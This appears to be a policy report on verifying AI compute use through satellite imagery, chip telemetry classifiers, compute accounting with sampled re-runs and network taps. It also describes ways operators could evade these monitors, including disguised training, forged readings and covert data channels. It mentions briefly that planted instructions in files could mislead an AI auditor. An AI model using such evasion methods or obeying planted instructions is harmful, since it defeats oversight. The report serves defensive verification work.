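Misidentifying the type of cooling causes much larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for the building, because it mistook air-cooled equipment for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans, though one can house tens of thousands of chips. Using more sources helps. For Abilene, six separate indications gave a range of 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

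Epoch AI's latest list has 99 data centres with a total power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because both the world total and the figures for the sites are uncertain.

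Satellite images are particularly good for checking construction schedules. The Federation of American Scientists compared pictures of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its developer, Khazna. The company announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but in late May workers were still laying the foundations of the main building, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised to have the site operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026.

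Once a building is finished, ordinary pictures reveal less because little changes on the outside. Thermal infrared images may help, since nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat. SatVu, a commercial operator, launched a thermal satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish areas about 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists expects heat from roofs, cooling equipment and substations to show up at that resolution, but has not tested this. Epoch AI already uses thermal pictures from drones to tell when some sites have started operating.

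### Foreign and undeclared sites

Satellite images are most useful where a government cannot demand permits or invoices. Epoch AI, for example, followed Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of land in October 2023 and judged that its first building was running by June 2025. The cooling fans had left coloured smears in the image, which happens when fans are turning because the camera records each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026 there was vapour above that building's cooling towers but none above the next building, where a crane was still standing. By August three buildings were running.

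The evidence for how much compute Horinger has is weaker than the evidence that it is operating. Epoch AI assumes that the site contains two types of Huawei chip, partly because those were available at the time, and uses a reported figure that about 76 percent of rack space in the area is occupied. A November summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the site at 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, while the newer figures in the table imply 5 to 6 percent. Either way, an American official can learn from public evidence that Horinger has much less compute than the largest American sites.

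Finding a site that nobody has mentioned is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look like any other large shed. The search becomes feasible when other clues narrow it to a county. Epoch AI found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, by looking for freshly cleared land and comparing the images with an Amazon site in Indiana. Public clues are scarcer in China. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then covered were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify.

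A hidden site could also be small. Ten thousand H100s, a tenth of the number at the example site, would cost around $250 million and need about 15 MW at 1.5 kilowatts each. The Federation of American Scientists limits its method to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones can fit into existing buildings without distinctive equipment outside. Yet ten thousand H100s could pass the European threshold in about a month. They would take ten times as long to pass the American one, so a company that wanted to pass it sooner would need a larger and more visible site.

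A government can also look for undeclared compute by subtracting the chips it has located from all the chips sold. With today's public data, the remainder is very large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents. If 46 percent of that were in known sites, nearly 11 million would be elsewhere, more than 100 times as much as in the example site. Most of it is probably in ordinary places that Epoch AI has not listed, such as smaller data centres and those that opened before 2024. But the remainder is many times the size of a large secret cluster, so it could include one. Requiring owners to declare their chips, and checking those declarations against sellers' records, would shrink the remainder far more than additional satellite images would.

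The supply of high-bandwidth memory also limits how many advanced AI chips a country can build in secret, because each chip needs this memory and few companies make it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produces for it in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Memory supply limits Huawei's production but not China's total compute, since Chinese companies may also hold smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI does not explicitly model how many of those chips have reached mainland China.

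### Why these records say little about use

Invoices, substations and cooling towers indicate a company's computing capacity, which stays the same when the company switches from training a model to serving customers. Even the most detailed public estimates do not separate these uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, and gives each a single total for research, training and inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. An official could use that figure to estimate the largest training run OpenAI could attempt, but not to determine whether such a run was under way.

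Cloud records come closest to showing how much computing power a company uses, but they too would probably have been inconclusive in September. If OpenAI had returned chips during its pause, its cloud provider would have recorded fewer chip-hours. But a large developer usually reserves chips for months or years, and its bill stays the same if they sit idle.

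## Meters inside the data centre that show what kind of work the chips are doing

Meters can record chips' power draw, temperature, clock speed and data exchange with other chips. Engineers call these readings telemetry. Workload classification means using them to work out what kind of work the chips are doing, such as training or inference. It could help officials check a company's account of how it uses its chips, since sales records and satellite images provide little information about this. Researchers have had good results in the laboratory, but the recent tests described here used at most eight chips at a time, or simulated data.

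### From a reading to an answer

The meter can go in several places:

- *On the chip.* Nvidia's chips have built-in counters for power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of them once a second, which did not measurably slow the chips down.
- *On the cable that feeds a chip.* A coil clamped around the cable measures the current from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took 10 million readings a second this way.
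- *At the power input of a rack or building.* One meter can cover thousands of chips, but it records only their combined power, and equipment in between may smooth out fast changes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter of this kind.
- *On the network between the chips.* This also has to be inside the building, because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the internal network, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out.

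Software then turns the readings into a label:

1. It cuts the recording into short windows, for example of 5 or 30 seconds.
2. For each window it calculates a few dozen numbers, such as how much the power varies and whether it rises and falls in a regular rhythm.
3. A classifier compares these numbers with patterns it learned from recordings of known work. Both laboratory teams used a random forest, which consists of several hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers and then votes. In Gargiulo and Kulp's version, one forest separates AI from other computing and a second separates training from inference.
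4. If the share of votes for training passes a threshold, the window gets that label. A regulator looking for secret training might set the threshold low and accept more false alarms.
5. A device on site adds up the labels and sends out only the totals.

A daily report on the 100,000-chip example site might list 68,000 chips as mostly doing inference, 30,000 as mostly doing training and 2,000 as idle. Any official could understand that, but someone on the staff would need to know how often the labels are wrong.

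### Why training and customer service look different

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. The model makes predictions from a batch of data, and the chips work out how to adjust its parameters, which takes about twice as much computation as the predictions. The chips then combine their results and update the model. In a large run, all the chips go through this step together about once a second. Their power draw drops by around 30 percent while they exchange results, according to published measurements used in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation. If the whole example site worked on one run, its power draw might dip by roughly 30 megawatts about once a second.

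Customers' requests arrive at random and vary in length, and the serving software keeps adding new requests and removing finished ones. Separate groups of chips also work independently, so the rises and falls in their power use partly cancel out. The combined power use of a hundred such groups fluctuates only about ten times as much as that of one group, whereas the combined power use of a hundred groups training in step fluctuates a hundred times as much.

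Inference can also produce a regular rhythm like that of training, for example when a company processes a large batch of documents overnight, or when servers do nothing but read customers' prompts under steady demand. A chip's own power management can add another rhythm. A meter that checks only for a rhythm would therefore sometimes wrongly flag an honest operator's inference as training.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it mixes both kinds of work. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) divides each step into four phases: the model generates answers, the system scores them, the chips update the model, and the updated model goes back to the chips that generate answers. *Jet-RL* (2026) describes how generating answers is so similar to serving customers that developers often use the same software for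 both. Generating answers also takes up most of the running time, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

A meter's readings depend on how the developer arranges the chips. *RollVerify* (2026) describes two arrangements. In one, the same chips alternate between generating answers and updating the model, so a meter would record long stretches of apparent inference broken up by bursts of training. In the other, separate groups of chips do the two jobs at the same time. A classifier would probably label the generating group's work as inference. That label describes the computation correctly, but it would mislead an official who wanted to know how much compute went into new models.

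The training examples listed for the tests below include no reinforcement learning runs. The nearest equivalents are runs in which an operator mixed training with inference to hide the training, and some of those were the hardest to detect. Officials should therefore be cautious about applying the published accuracy figures to current frontier training.

### What the tests found

Kimpson (2026) also ran a laboratory test, described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, that recorded only the work an operator had declared and flagged anything that did not resemble it. The other detectors were designed to recognise training itself.

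| Test | Hardware and readings | Sample | Main result | Result against disguises new to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in counters on 9 types of Nvidia chip, up to 8 chips at a time | 1,404 runs, 421 of them disguised | 98.2% accuracy | 95.2% on average, but 43–87% when the operator had studied an earlier classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one H200 chip | 930 honest and 680 disguised five-second recordings | 97% accuracy on honest recordings | At least 99% for three disguises and 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
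| Kimpson | Current to one H200 chip | 23.4 hours, one small model | All 188 hidden training episodes found, with a median delay of 3 seconds | At least 99.9% of windows, though the disguises were not tailored to the detector |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre | 200 five-minute traces per case | At least 96% of undisguised training found | As low as 27% of five-minute windows, but at least 87% of runs within a day |

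An accuracy of 98 percent still produces many errors at a large site. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3 percent of other work as training. If the example site did nothing but inference, the classifier would mislabel about 3,000 chips at any moment. An official could probably dismiss most of these errors, because a large training run would occupy thousands of connected chips for days, while the errors would be scattered and brief. It would be much harder to tell whether some of the flagged chips were doing a small training run.

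Rahman and Tajdari played both operator and inspector over five rounds, inventing ways to disguise training and then retraining the classifier to catch them. In the last round, the operator kept a copy of the previous classifier and stopped training whenever the copy's output suggested that the training might be detected. Such tricks evaded the previous classifier up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught every trick it had been trained on and 43 to 87 percent of similar new ones. A regulator would therefore have to keep its classifier secret and update it often.

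Hiding training also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a 90-day run would take about 125 to 293 days. The disguise that was hardest to detect combined ordinary inference with short updates to a small add-on, leaving most of the model unchanged, which limits what the model can learn. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when the chips update the model, and it caught most of these runs.

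Kimpson's method needs no examples of training or disguises, but it depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can end up classifying training as normal. In one test, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the threshold completely hid one of the disguised training runs, and no alarm showed that anything was wrong. An inspector would have to be present while the operator made the recordings over several days, then test the detector with known training. Even a correct alarm would show only that the chips did something undeclared, which might be harmless.

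Meters at the building's power input would be the easiest to install. Kimpson and colleagues found that the meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. An ordinary meter that reports once a minute would miss the rhythm of training. In their simulation, the detector still found training when it made up only a fifth of the load. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each training step, but in a small experiment the disguised model needed 93 percent more computation to learn as much.

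These results depend on how well the simulation matches a real site, and its model of serving customers has not been checked against measurements. The simulation also leaves out large batteries between the chips and the meter, which could flatten the load completely. Companies may install these for legitimate reasons, since rapid swings in demand are a problem for the grid. The verifier could put a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

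### Why a power meter cannot measure the amount of hidden work

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that a power meter alone sets only a weak limit on how much undeclared computation a site could have done. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the energy needed for one operation varied about 25-fold depending on the number format and the values involved. An operator can run its declared work in a way that uses less energy, then use the energy saved for undeclared work, leaving the total unchanged.

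The paper describes a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41 percent of the chip's theoretical capacity. If the same fraction applied to the example site, the operator could hide about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 11 days. An ordinary run using the entire site at 40 percent utilisation would perform about the same amount of work in that time.

Re-running the declared work to see how much energy it should have used, together with other restrictions on the operator, lowered the limit to 5.9 percent. At the example site, that would be about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the European threshold for a single model.

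### Forged readings and leaked secrets

An operator that controls a chip's software can invent the chip's readings or replay readings recorded during innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari assume that this cannot happen. For that to be true, they write, the counters would have to send their readings to the monitoring software along a path the operator cannot alter, the hardware would have to sign the readings digitally, and the chip would have to check that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues write that such protected paths and software do not yet exist.

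The problem is smaller when a cloud provider monitors its own customers. A customer controls its programs but normally not the machine they run on, so the provider could use the built-in counters much sooner than a regulator could. The counters would add the record of actual use that the know-your-customer proposals lack. A government would still have to trust the provider, which is difficult when the provider is also the developer.

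For a company that owns its chips, an independent meter outside the chips is more promising. The verifier would own the meter, seal it so that any tampering shows, and send inspectors to check the seals and wiring. The operator could still change the work itself to make the readings misleading, but that usually slows the work or reduces how much the model learns. The disadvantage is that the example site would need 100,000 clamps if each chip had its own, as in the laboratory tests. Metering whole racks or rows would reduce that number, but Kimpson did not test one probe on several chips at once.

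Companies also have good reason to worry about what a precise meter might reveal. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to work out a model's architecture and even its parameters. Detailed recordings held by a regulator could also leak, as could the reports that BIS proposed to collect.

One solution is to process the recordings inside the building and let only the labels out. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, defines data-centre metering partly as inferring the type of work without any sensitive information leaving the site. Taking readings less often should also reveal less, and Gargiulo and Kulp lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256. Rahman and Tajdari's counters do not read a model's parameters or training data.

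Limited outputs make errors harder to investigate, however. If an official receives the label "training" and the company disputes it, someone has to look at the underlying recording. The two sides could keep recent recordings in a sealed store on site and open it only when both are present. Both would also need to inspect the device before it is used, so that the company can check that it sends out only the labels and the government can check that the company cannot change them.

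### Plans for larger tests

The tests so far are small partly because the independent researchers who would readily publish recordings, along with what each chip was doing, have only a few chips. Frontier developers have large clusters but probably won't disclose that information.

A recent proposal for an Open Compute Verification Observatory would use publicly funded clusters instead. Their operators would publish the chips' readings with a record of the work, so that anyone could develop a classifier and try to defeat it. The suggested starting point is Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, which researchers used to build the open model Apertus. Operators would begin with the chips' built-in counters because these need no new equipment. Participants could later add power probes, network taps and cryptographic checks, and agree on common standards.

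Participation would be voluntary, so the observatory would mostly cover organisations that nobody suspects. A company might also join to appear open while avoiding real checks. The proposal acknowledges both problems and presents the observatory as a place to develop methods, not to police anyone. That seems a reasonable aim, since recordings from thousands of connected chips would show whether the simulated rhythm exists at a real site, even if only honest organisations took part. Recordings of reinforcement learning would be especially useful.

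IFP recommended a more ambitious programme in August 2026. It called the technology immature and cited an optimistic count of barely 50 people working on AI verification worldwide. Its main proposal is a consortium led jointly by industry and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium would:

- arrange shared test hardware, since one rack-sized system can cost more than $3 million and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions;
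- offer prizes for well-defined problems, including workload classification from telemetry;
- run a contest in which teams make mock agreements about how to use their clusters, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated;
- build a pilot data centre that combines the successful methods, probably after several smaller attempts.

The contest addresses the biggest weakness of the existing research, which is that the same people usually designed both the detector and the disguises. Each team would get a cluster of less than 1 megawatt and run training, reinforcement learning or inference on it. Such a cluster could hold several hundred chips, far more than the published tests used but less than 1 percent of the example site.

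### What meters could have shown about OpenAI's pause

If reliable meters had covered all of OpenAI's declared chips before 20 September and OpenAI had stopped a large pretraining run, chip-level meters could have registered the change within seconds, and a meter at the building's input within five or ten minutes. Officials would have wanted to watch for longer before drawing conclusions, because some alarms could have been false. At the 1 percent false-alarm rate in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, one building meter would give about 32 false alarms over 11 days. Their method for combining a full day of readings gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

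The restart would have been just as visible, so an official could have known on 1 October that large-scale training had resumed, 22 days before OpenAI said so.

The meters would have provided weaker evidence about the work that OpenAI described. If the paused run used reinforcement learning, the meters might have shown fewer training bursts, but the chips that generated answers could have switched to serving customers with little change in their readings. OpenAI also said it had paused evaluation and inference with tools, and the meters would probably have labelled both the same way as ordinary use by customers.

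Meters also cannot show which model the chips are training. The pause covered only OpenAI's most capable models, so the company could have kept training smaller ones without breaking its word. If the daily report had shown 5,000 chips still training on 25 September, an official would have had to ask OpenAI which model they were training and check the answer against the company's records.

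## Full accounts of chip time, checked by re-running samples of the work

Researchers have proposed a method called compute accounting to test whether officials can trust a company's own records. The operator accounts for all its chip time, and the verifier re-runs a random sample of the work. Parts of the method work in the laboratory, but nobody appears to have tried all of it on a large data centre.

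### From a list of chips to an unexplained remainder

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. At the 100,000-chip example site, this could work as follows each quarter:

1. The operator lists its chips by type and location. Inspectors count them, compare the list with the seller's records and install cameras so that no chip leaves unnoticed. Over 90 days the site has 9 million chip-days.
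2. The operator records each job: which chips it used and when, the code and data, and the state of the model before and after. Idle time and repairs go into the record too.
3. The operator sends the verifier a short fingerprint of every record, so that it cannot change the records later without the verifier noticing.
4. The verifier then picks records at random.
5. The operator takes the chosen records to a facility that both sides trust. Software there compares them with the fingerprints, repeats the work and compares the results.
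6. The verifier subtracts the explained chip-days from 9 million and compares the remainder with what a hidden run would need.

The fingerprint is a cryptographic commitment, calculated with a hash function that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the file, so the verifier can't read the record from the string alone, but will notice if the operator later produces a different record. A dishonest operator can still commit to a false record, but has to settle on it before learning which part it will have to defend.

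For training, the verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. For answers to customers' requests, it re-runs some of the requests on the declared model and checks that the answers match the recorded ones.

### How many re-runs are enough

At 40 percent utilisation, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, a run that reaches the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP takes up 32 percent of the site's chip time for the quarter. If the operator hid such a run with false records, those records would cover about a third of the site's chip time.

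Let *f* be the false share. One random pick misses it with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* picks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore:

Probability of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Hidden run | Chip-days | Share of the quarter | Re-runs for 95% confidence | Re-runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | 32% | 8 | 12 |
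| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 | 3.2% | 92 | 141 |
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 9,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of re-runs needed depends on what share of the account is false, not on the size of the site. But a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger site's chip time, so catching it takes more re-runs. At a site with a million such chips, catching a 10²⁵ FLOP run would take about 930 re-runs.

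The small numbers in the table depend on several assumptions:

- *The list of chips is complete.* Ten thousand unlisted chips could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a quarter, even if every record from the example site were true.
- *The verifier samples chip time at random.* If it gave every job the same chance instead, the operator could hide one huge false job among 10,000 small genuine ones.
- *Every false record fails its check.* If half of them passed, the verifier would need 18 and 185 re-runs instead of 8 and 92.
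- *Every true record passes.* If technical faults made 1 percent of honest re-runs fail, a set of 92 would include at least one failure about 60 percent of the time.

The amount of computing each re-run needs depends on how finely the operator divides its records. Suppose a training run uses 30,000 of the site's chips. Repeating one hour of it takes 1,250 chip-days, so 92 such samples would take a re-run facility with 1,000 chips 115 days, longer than the quarter itself. Repeating one minute takes about 21 chip-days, so 92 samples would take the facility about two days. But the operator would then have to save the model every minute. At one terabyte per copy, the saved copies would total about 130 petabytes a quarter. The drives would be affordable, but saving so often might slow the training down.

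### Genuine work can also hide chip time

A job can be real and still take less chip time than the operator claims. Suppose the operator records 9 million chip-days of genuine work at 40 percent utilisation, but its engineers reach 50 percent. The work then takes only 7.2 million chip-days, and every re-run still gives the right result. That leaves 1.8 million chip-days, enough for a hidden run of about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the American threshold but nearly eight times the European one.

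Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose three ways to deal with this. The simplest is to assume that the operator works efficiently:

Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (theoretical operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

If the verifier assumes 50 percent utilisation, the operator gains nothing by secretly reaching that level. But an honest operator that manages only 40 percent can then account for only 80 percent of its chip time, and appears to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the highest utilisation achievable in practice and helping the operator reach it.

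Power readings would give the verifier only a rough estimate of how many operations the chips performed, because the energy needed for one operation varies widely, as the tests of power meters showed. The verifier's remaining option is to compare the readings with those the declared job produces on similar hardware. An operator might be able to compress a job while keeping its pattern of readings, but nobody yet knows how hard that would be.

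To rule out a 10²⁵ FLOP run at the example site, the verifier would have to keep the unexplained share below about 3 percent. That margin is narrow because utilisation can vary from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the hardware. Baker and colleagues expect checks from outside the chips to suit mainly rules that tolerate a small undeclared share. At a site of this size, the American threshold looks much easier to check than the European one.

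### The six-layer scheme

Baker and colleagues place compute accounting in a larger scheme for agreements between rival states. Their study is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. It draws on 18 expert interviews and has not gone through peer review. The scheme covers the use of thousands of chips over several months, and has to show both that the declared work is genuine and that no large undeclared work exists, at known or hidden sites. It has six layers:

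1. Security features in the chips log what each chip runs and sign the log.
2. Network taps copy samples of the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work.
3. Sensors measure power draw and similar signals, and a separate facility re-runs samples of the work.
4. Whistleblower programmes give employees a protected way to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview employees and look for inconsistencies.
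6. Intelligence agencies gather evidence, with or without the operator's cooperation.

Each layer, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance by itself. The layers should also protect one another. For example, an operator that wanted to fool the sensors would need engineers, and one of them might report it.

This scheme places taps inside the data centre, where they could monitor the computation most directly. However, chips exchange terabytes of data per second, and tapping the links between them would mean redesigning advanced parts that manufacturers keep secret. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and follow more open standards. But one tap on these links would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only samples. According to Baker and colleagues, showing from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared code is an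 unsolved problem.

The three layers that rely on people need no new hardware. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models, so a large secret project might involve many potential witnesses. Companies could regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls. If everyone stays for the same length of time, the employer cannot tell who reported something. Employees could also check the company's declarations about their own work and point out anything false.

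It is unclear how well this would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team. Companies may also need fewer people as AI systems do more of the engineering, which would leave fewer witnesses.

### Recording traffic at the edge of the data centre

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put the tap where the data centre connects to the outside world. There are fewer links to watch there, and they use ordinary internet standards. The design works like this:

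1. A customer's request arrives, and the operator's equipment decrypts it.
2. A gateway device copies the traffic in both directions, divides it into groups of packets and calculates a hash of each group.
3. The device sends only the hashes to the verifier. A piece of glass that splits the light in the cable gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends, so that it can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.
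4. The operator stores the original traffic and notes which job each hash belongs to.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes. The operator supplies the matching traffic to the re-run facility, which repeats the work and checks that it produces the same packets.

An operator could smuggle information past the device in details that nobody normally checks, such as the port number of a connection or the timing of packets. The device therefore overwrites details such as port numbers with random numbers that both sides help to generate, and sends the packets on a fixed schedule.

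The device's main weakness is that it records what goes in and out, but not what the chips do in between. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that a tap at the edge is meant to stop the results of a hidden run from getting out, and does not directly prevent the run itself. A secretly trained model is of little use if nobody can take it away or ask it questions. But a few short answers from such a model might be valuable, and an operator could get those out with very little capacity. An official who wants to know whether training is under way would therefore need more evidence.

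*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a fuller system built around the same kind of tap. It is a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Taps could surround groups of a few hundred chips instead of the whole building. This suits running models for customers, because one copy of a model fits inside a group and mainly text crosses the boundary. Training needs either a boundary around the entire cluster or much faster taps on its internal network. For reinforcement learning, taps around each group would probably record the answers that one set of chips generates and another set uses for training. Those records would help identify reinforcement learning, which is the hardest kind of work to classify from power readings.

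The system also fails if data can leave by another route, such as a hidden cable, a radio signal or the power line. Guards and sensors would have to watch for these. Cankaya thinks blocking every such signal is unrealistic, and aims to keep them below about a kilobit per second. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak.

### A re-run facility that neither side fully controls

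The re-run facility has to handle the operator's most valuable secrets without leaking them and give the verifier a result it can trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and secure the computers, while the operator controls everything around them. The operator would block radio signals, limit what the cables can carry and make sure nobody leaves with a storage device.

Cankaya's draft proposes a different design because the operator and the verifier may each distrust the other's chips. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The draft therefore calls for at least three small clusters in the operator's data centre, perhaps one rack each. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. The clusters receive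 the same inputs and repeat the same work, and their only outside connections are closely controlled links. A result leaves the facility only if all the clusters produce the same one.

Each cluster can use ordinary AI chips even if its owner does not trust them. A simple, secure computer gives the chips the inputs but not the recorded answer, so they can match that answer only by running the computation.

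### Runs that do not repeat exactly

Re-running is useful only if honestly reported work gives the same result twice, and AI work often doesn't. One reason is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer rounds to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among many small units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The number of requests a model handles together can also affect the rounding. Another reason is that a model picks its words partly at random.

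The operator can remove most of this variation by logging the random numbers, the software version, the type of chip and the number of requests in each batch. It can also make the model calculate with whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition. Cankaya has written software that exactly reproduces an AI chip's rounding and has tried it on Qwen3 4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. Cankaya and colleagues also cite code published in 2026 by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that makes a large commercial model give repeatable results, supposedly with little loss of speed.

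Otherwise the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a model's answers. If each chip at the example site produced 2,000 tokens per second, the operator could smuggle out 20 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under five days. This assumes that the whole site serves customers at full capacity and that the operator controls every answer.

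### Faked and duplicated work

An operator could also try to produce false records that pass the check. Baker and colleagues discuss several ways:

- *Joining records of different runs.* A few random re-runs would probably miss the joins. The verifier could instead run a cheap test on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters.
- *Fake training code.* The code might appear to train a model but simply copy in finished parameters hidden in the data. The verifier could require a standard program structure and substitute its own code for the key calculation.
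- *Carefully chosen data.* An operator might arrange data so that training seems to lead to a model it already has. Requiring a random starting point and a random order of data makes this much harder. The verifier can also test whether the model remembers the data it saw most recently, as it should.
- *Duplicates.* An operator might do a job once and record it five times. The verifier can search for identical or nearly identical records and require the operator to store results that it needs again. Some repetition is normal, though, because training software often recalculates intermediate results to save time on fetching them from memory.
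- *Padding.* The code may contain unnecessary calculations that the operator claims to have run but skipped. Of the ways to inflate the amount of declared work, this looks the hardest to counter.

Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and someone may invent a trick that gets past all of the defences. Reinforcement learning is a particular problem because the model generates its own data as it trains, so the operator can't put the data in a random order beforehand. The verifier would instead have to check how the model generated the data.

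### Keeping secrets and customers' data

The operator has to keep its records until the verifier can no longer ask for them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate the storage cost for a cluster of 100,000 chips, the same number as at the example site. They deliberately assume a wasteful format in which every token travels in its own 200-byte message. A year of traffic would then fill 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre.

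Privacy is a harder problem than cost. The records include customers' conversations, and some AI companies offer to keep none of their business customers' data. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting records after a few days, storing only a random sample, or letting large customers keep their own logs. But if records are deleted early, they can't be used to answer later questions. If OpenAI had deleted its September records after a week, nobody could have re-run that work when the company announced the restart on 23 October.

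Even hashes can leak information if the contents are easy to guess. A hash of a single token has only about 200,000 possible inputs, so the verifier could try them all. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the re-run facility. Such a proof shows mathematically that a calculation is correct, without revealing the data to the verifier. Cankaya cites a test in which one A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had correctly processed 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, slightly more than the 92 checks in the table above. But the test covered a fairly small model answering requests, and an official would also want proofs about the training of much larger models.

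### Chips missing from the list

Sales records and satellite images can help find undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues would also follow random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them, checking where each chip is and who owns it. Many existing chips have no such history, so inspectors would have to trace them retroactively.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret buildings, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. They also suggest that the operator could make some chips less of a concern by dividing them into groups of, for example, 128 and severely limiting the data that flows in and out of each group. The groups could still answer customers' text requests but no longer work together efficiently on a large training run.

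### Certificates from the chips, and AI inspectors

In chip-based attestation, a chip could produce its own evidence by signing a certificate that states which code, model and data it used. The signature relies on a secret key in the chip, so the operator can't forge it without extracting the key or defeating the chip's security. This would be the most direct evidence, and it could identify the exact model. Some chips already have related security features, and developers released a limited version of such certificates in 2023.

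The security of today's chips is the main obstacle. Intel reported that people found 55 weaknesses in 2024 in security features of this kind made by Intel and its rival AMD. Owners can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Certificates may still be good enough for a cloud provider checking an ordinary customer, but not yet for a state checking a rival.

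AI systems could help examine the records inside the re-run facility. Repeating a job shows that it happened, but someone still has to classify it, for example as research or customer service. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which Anthropic's model Claude read measurements from chips and judged whether they were training a model and how large that model was. Another design lets an AI auditor read private files but answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". An operator could plant instructions in the files to mislead the auditor, and researchers do not yet know how reliably auditors would resist this.

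### What exists and what is still on paper

| Part of the system | Built or tested so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and recording network traffic | Commercial products; the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 such devices | Tests against an AI operator that tries to cheat |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | A reprogrammed network switch that handles 100 gigabits per second | A version that both sides can check |
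| The complete gateway device | A software simulation at about 39 megabits per second | Any hardware demonstration |
| Exact re-runs | Emulation of one small model | Speed, and tests on frontier models |
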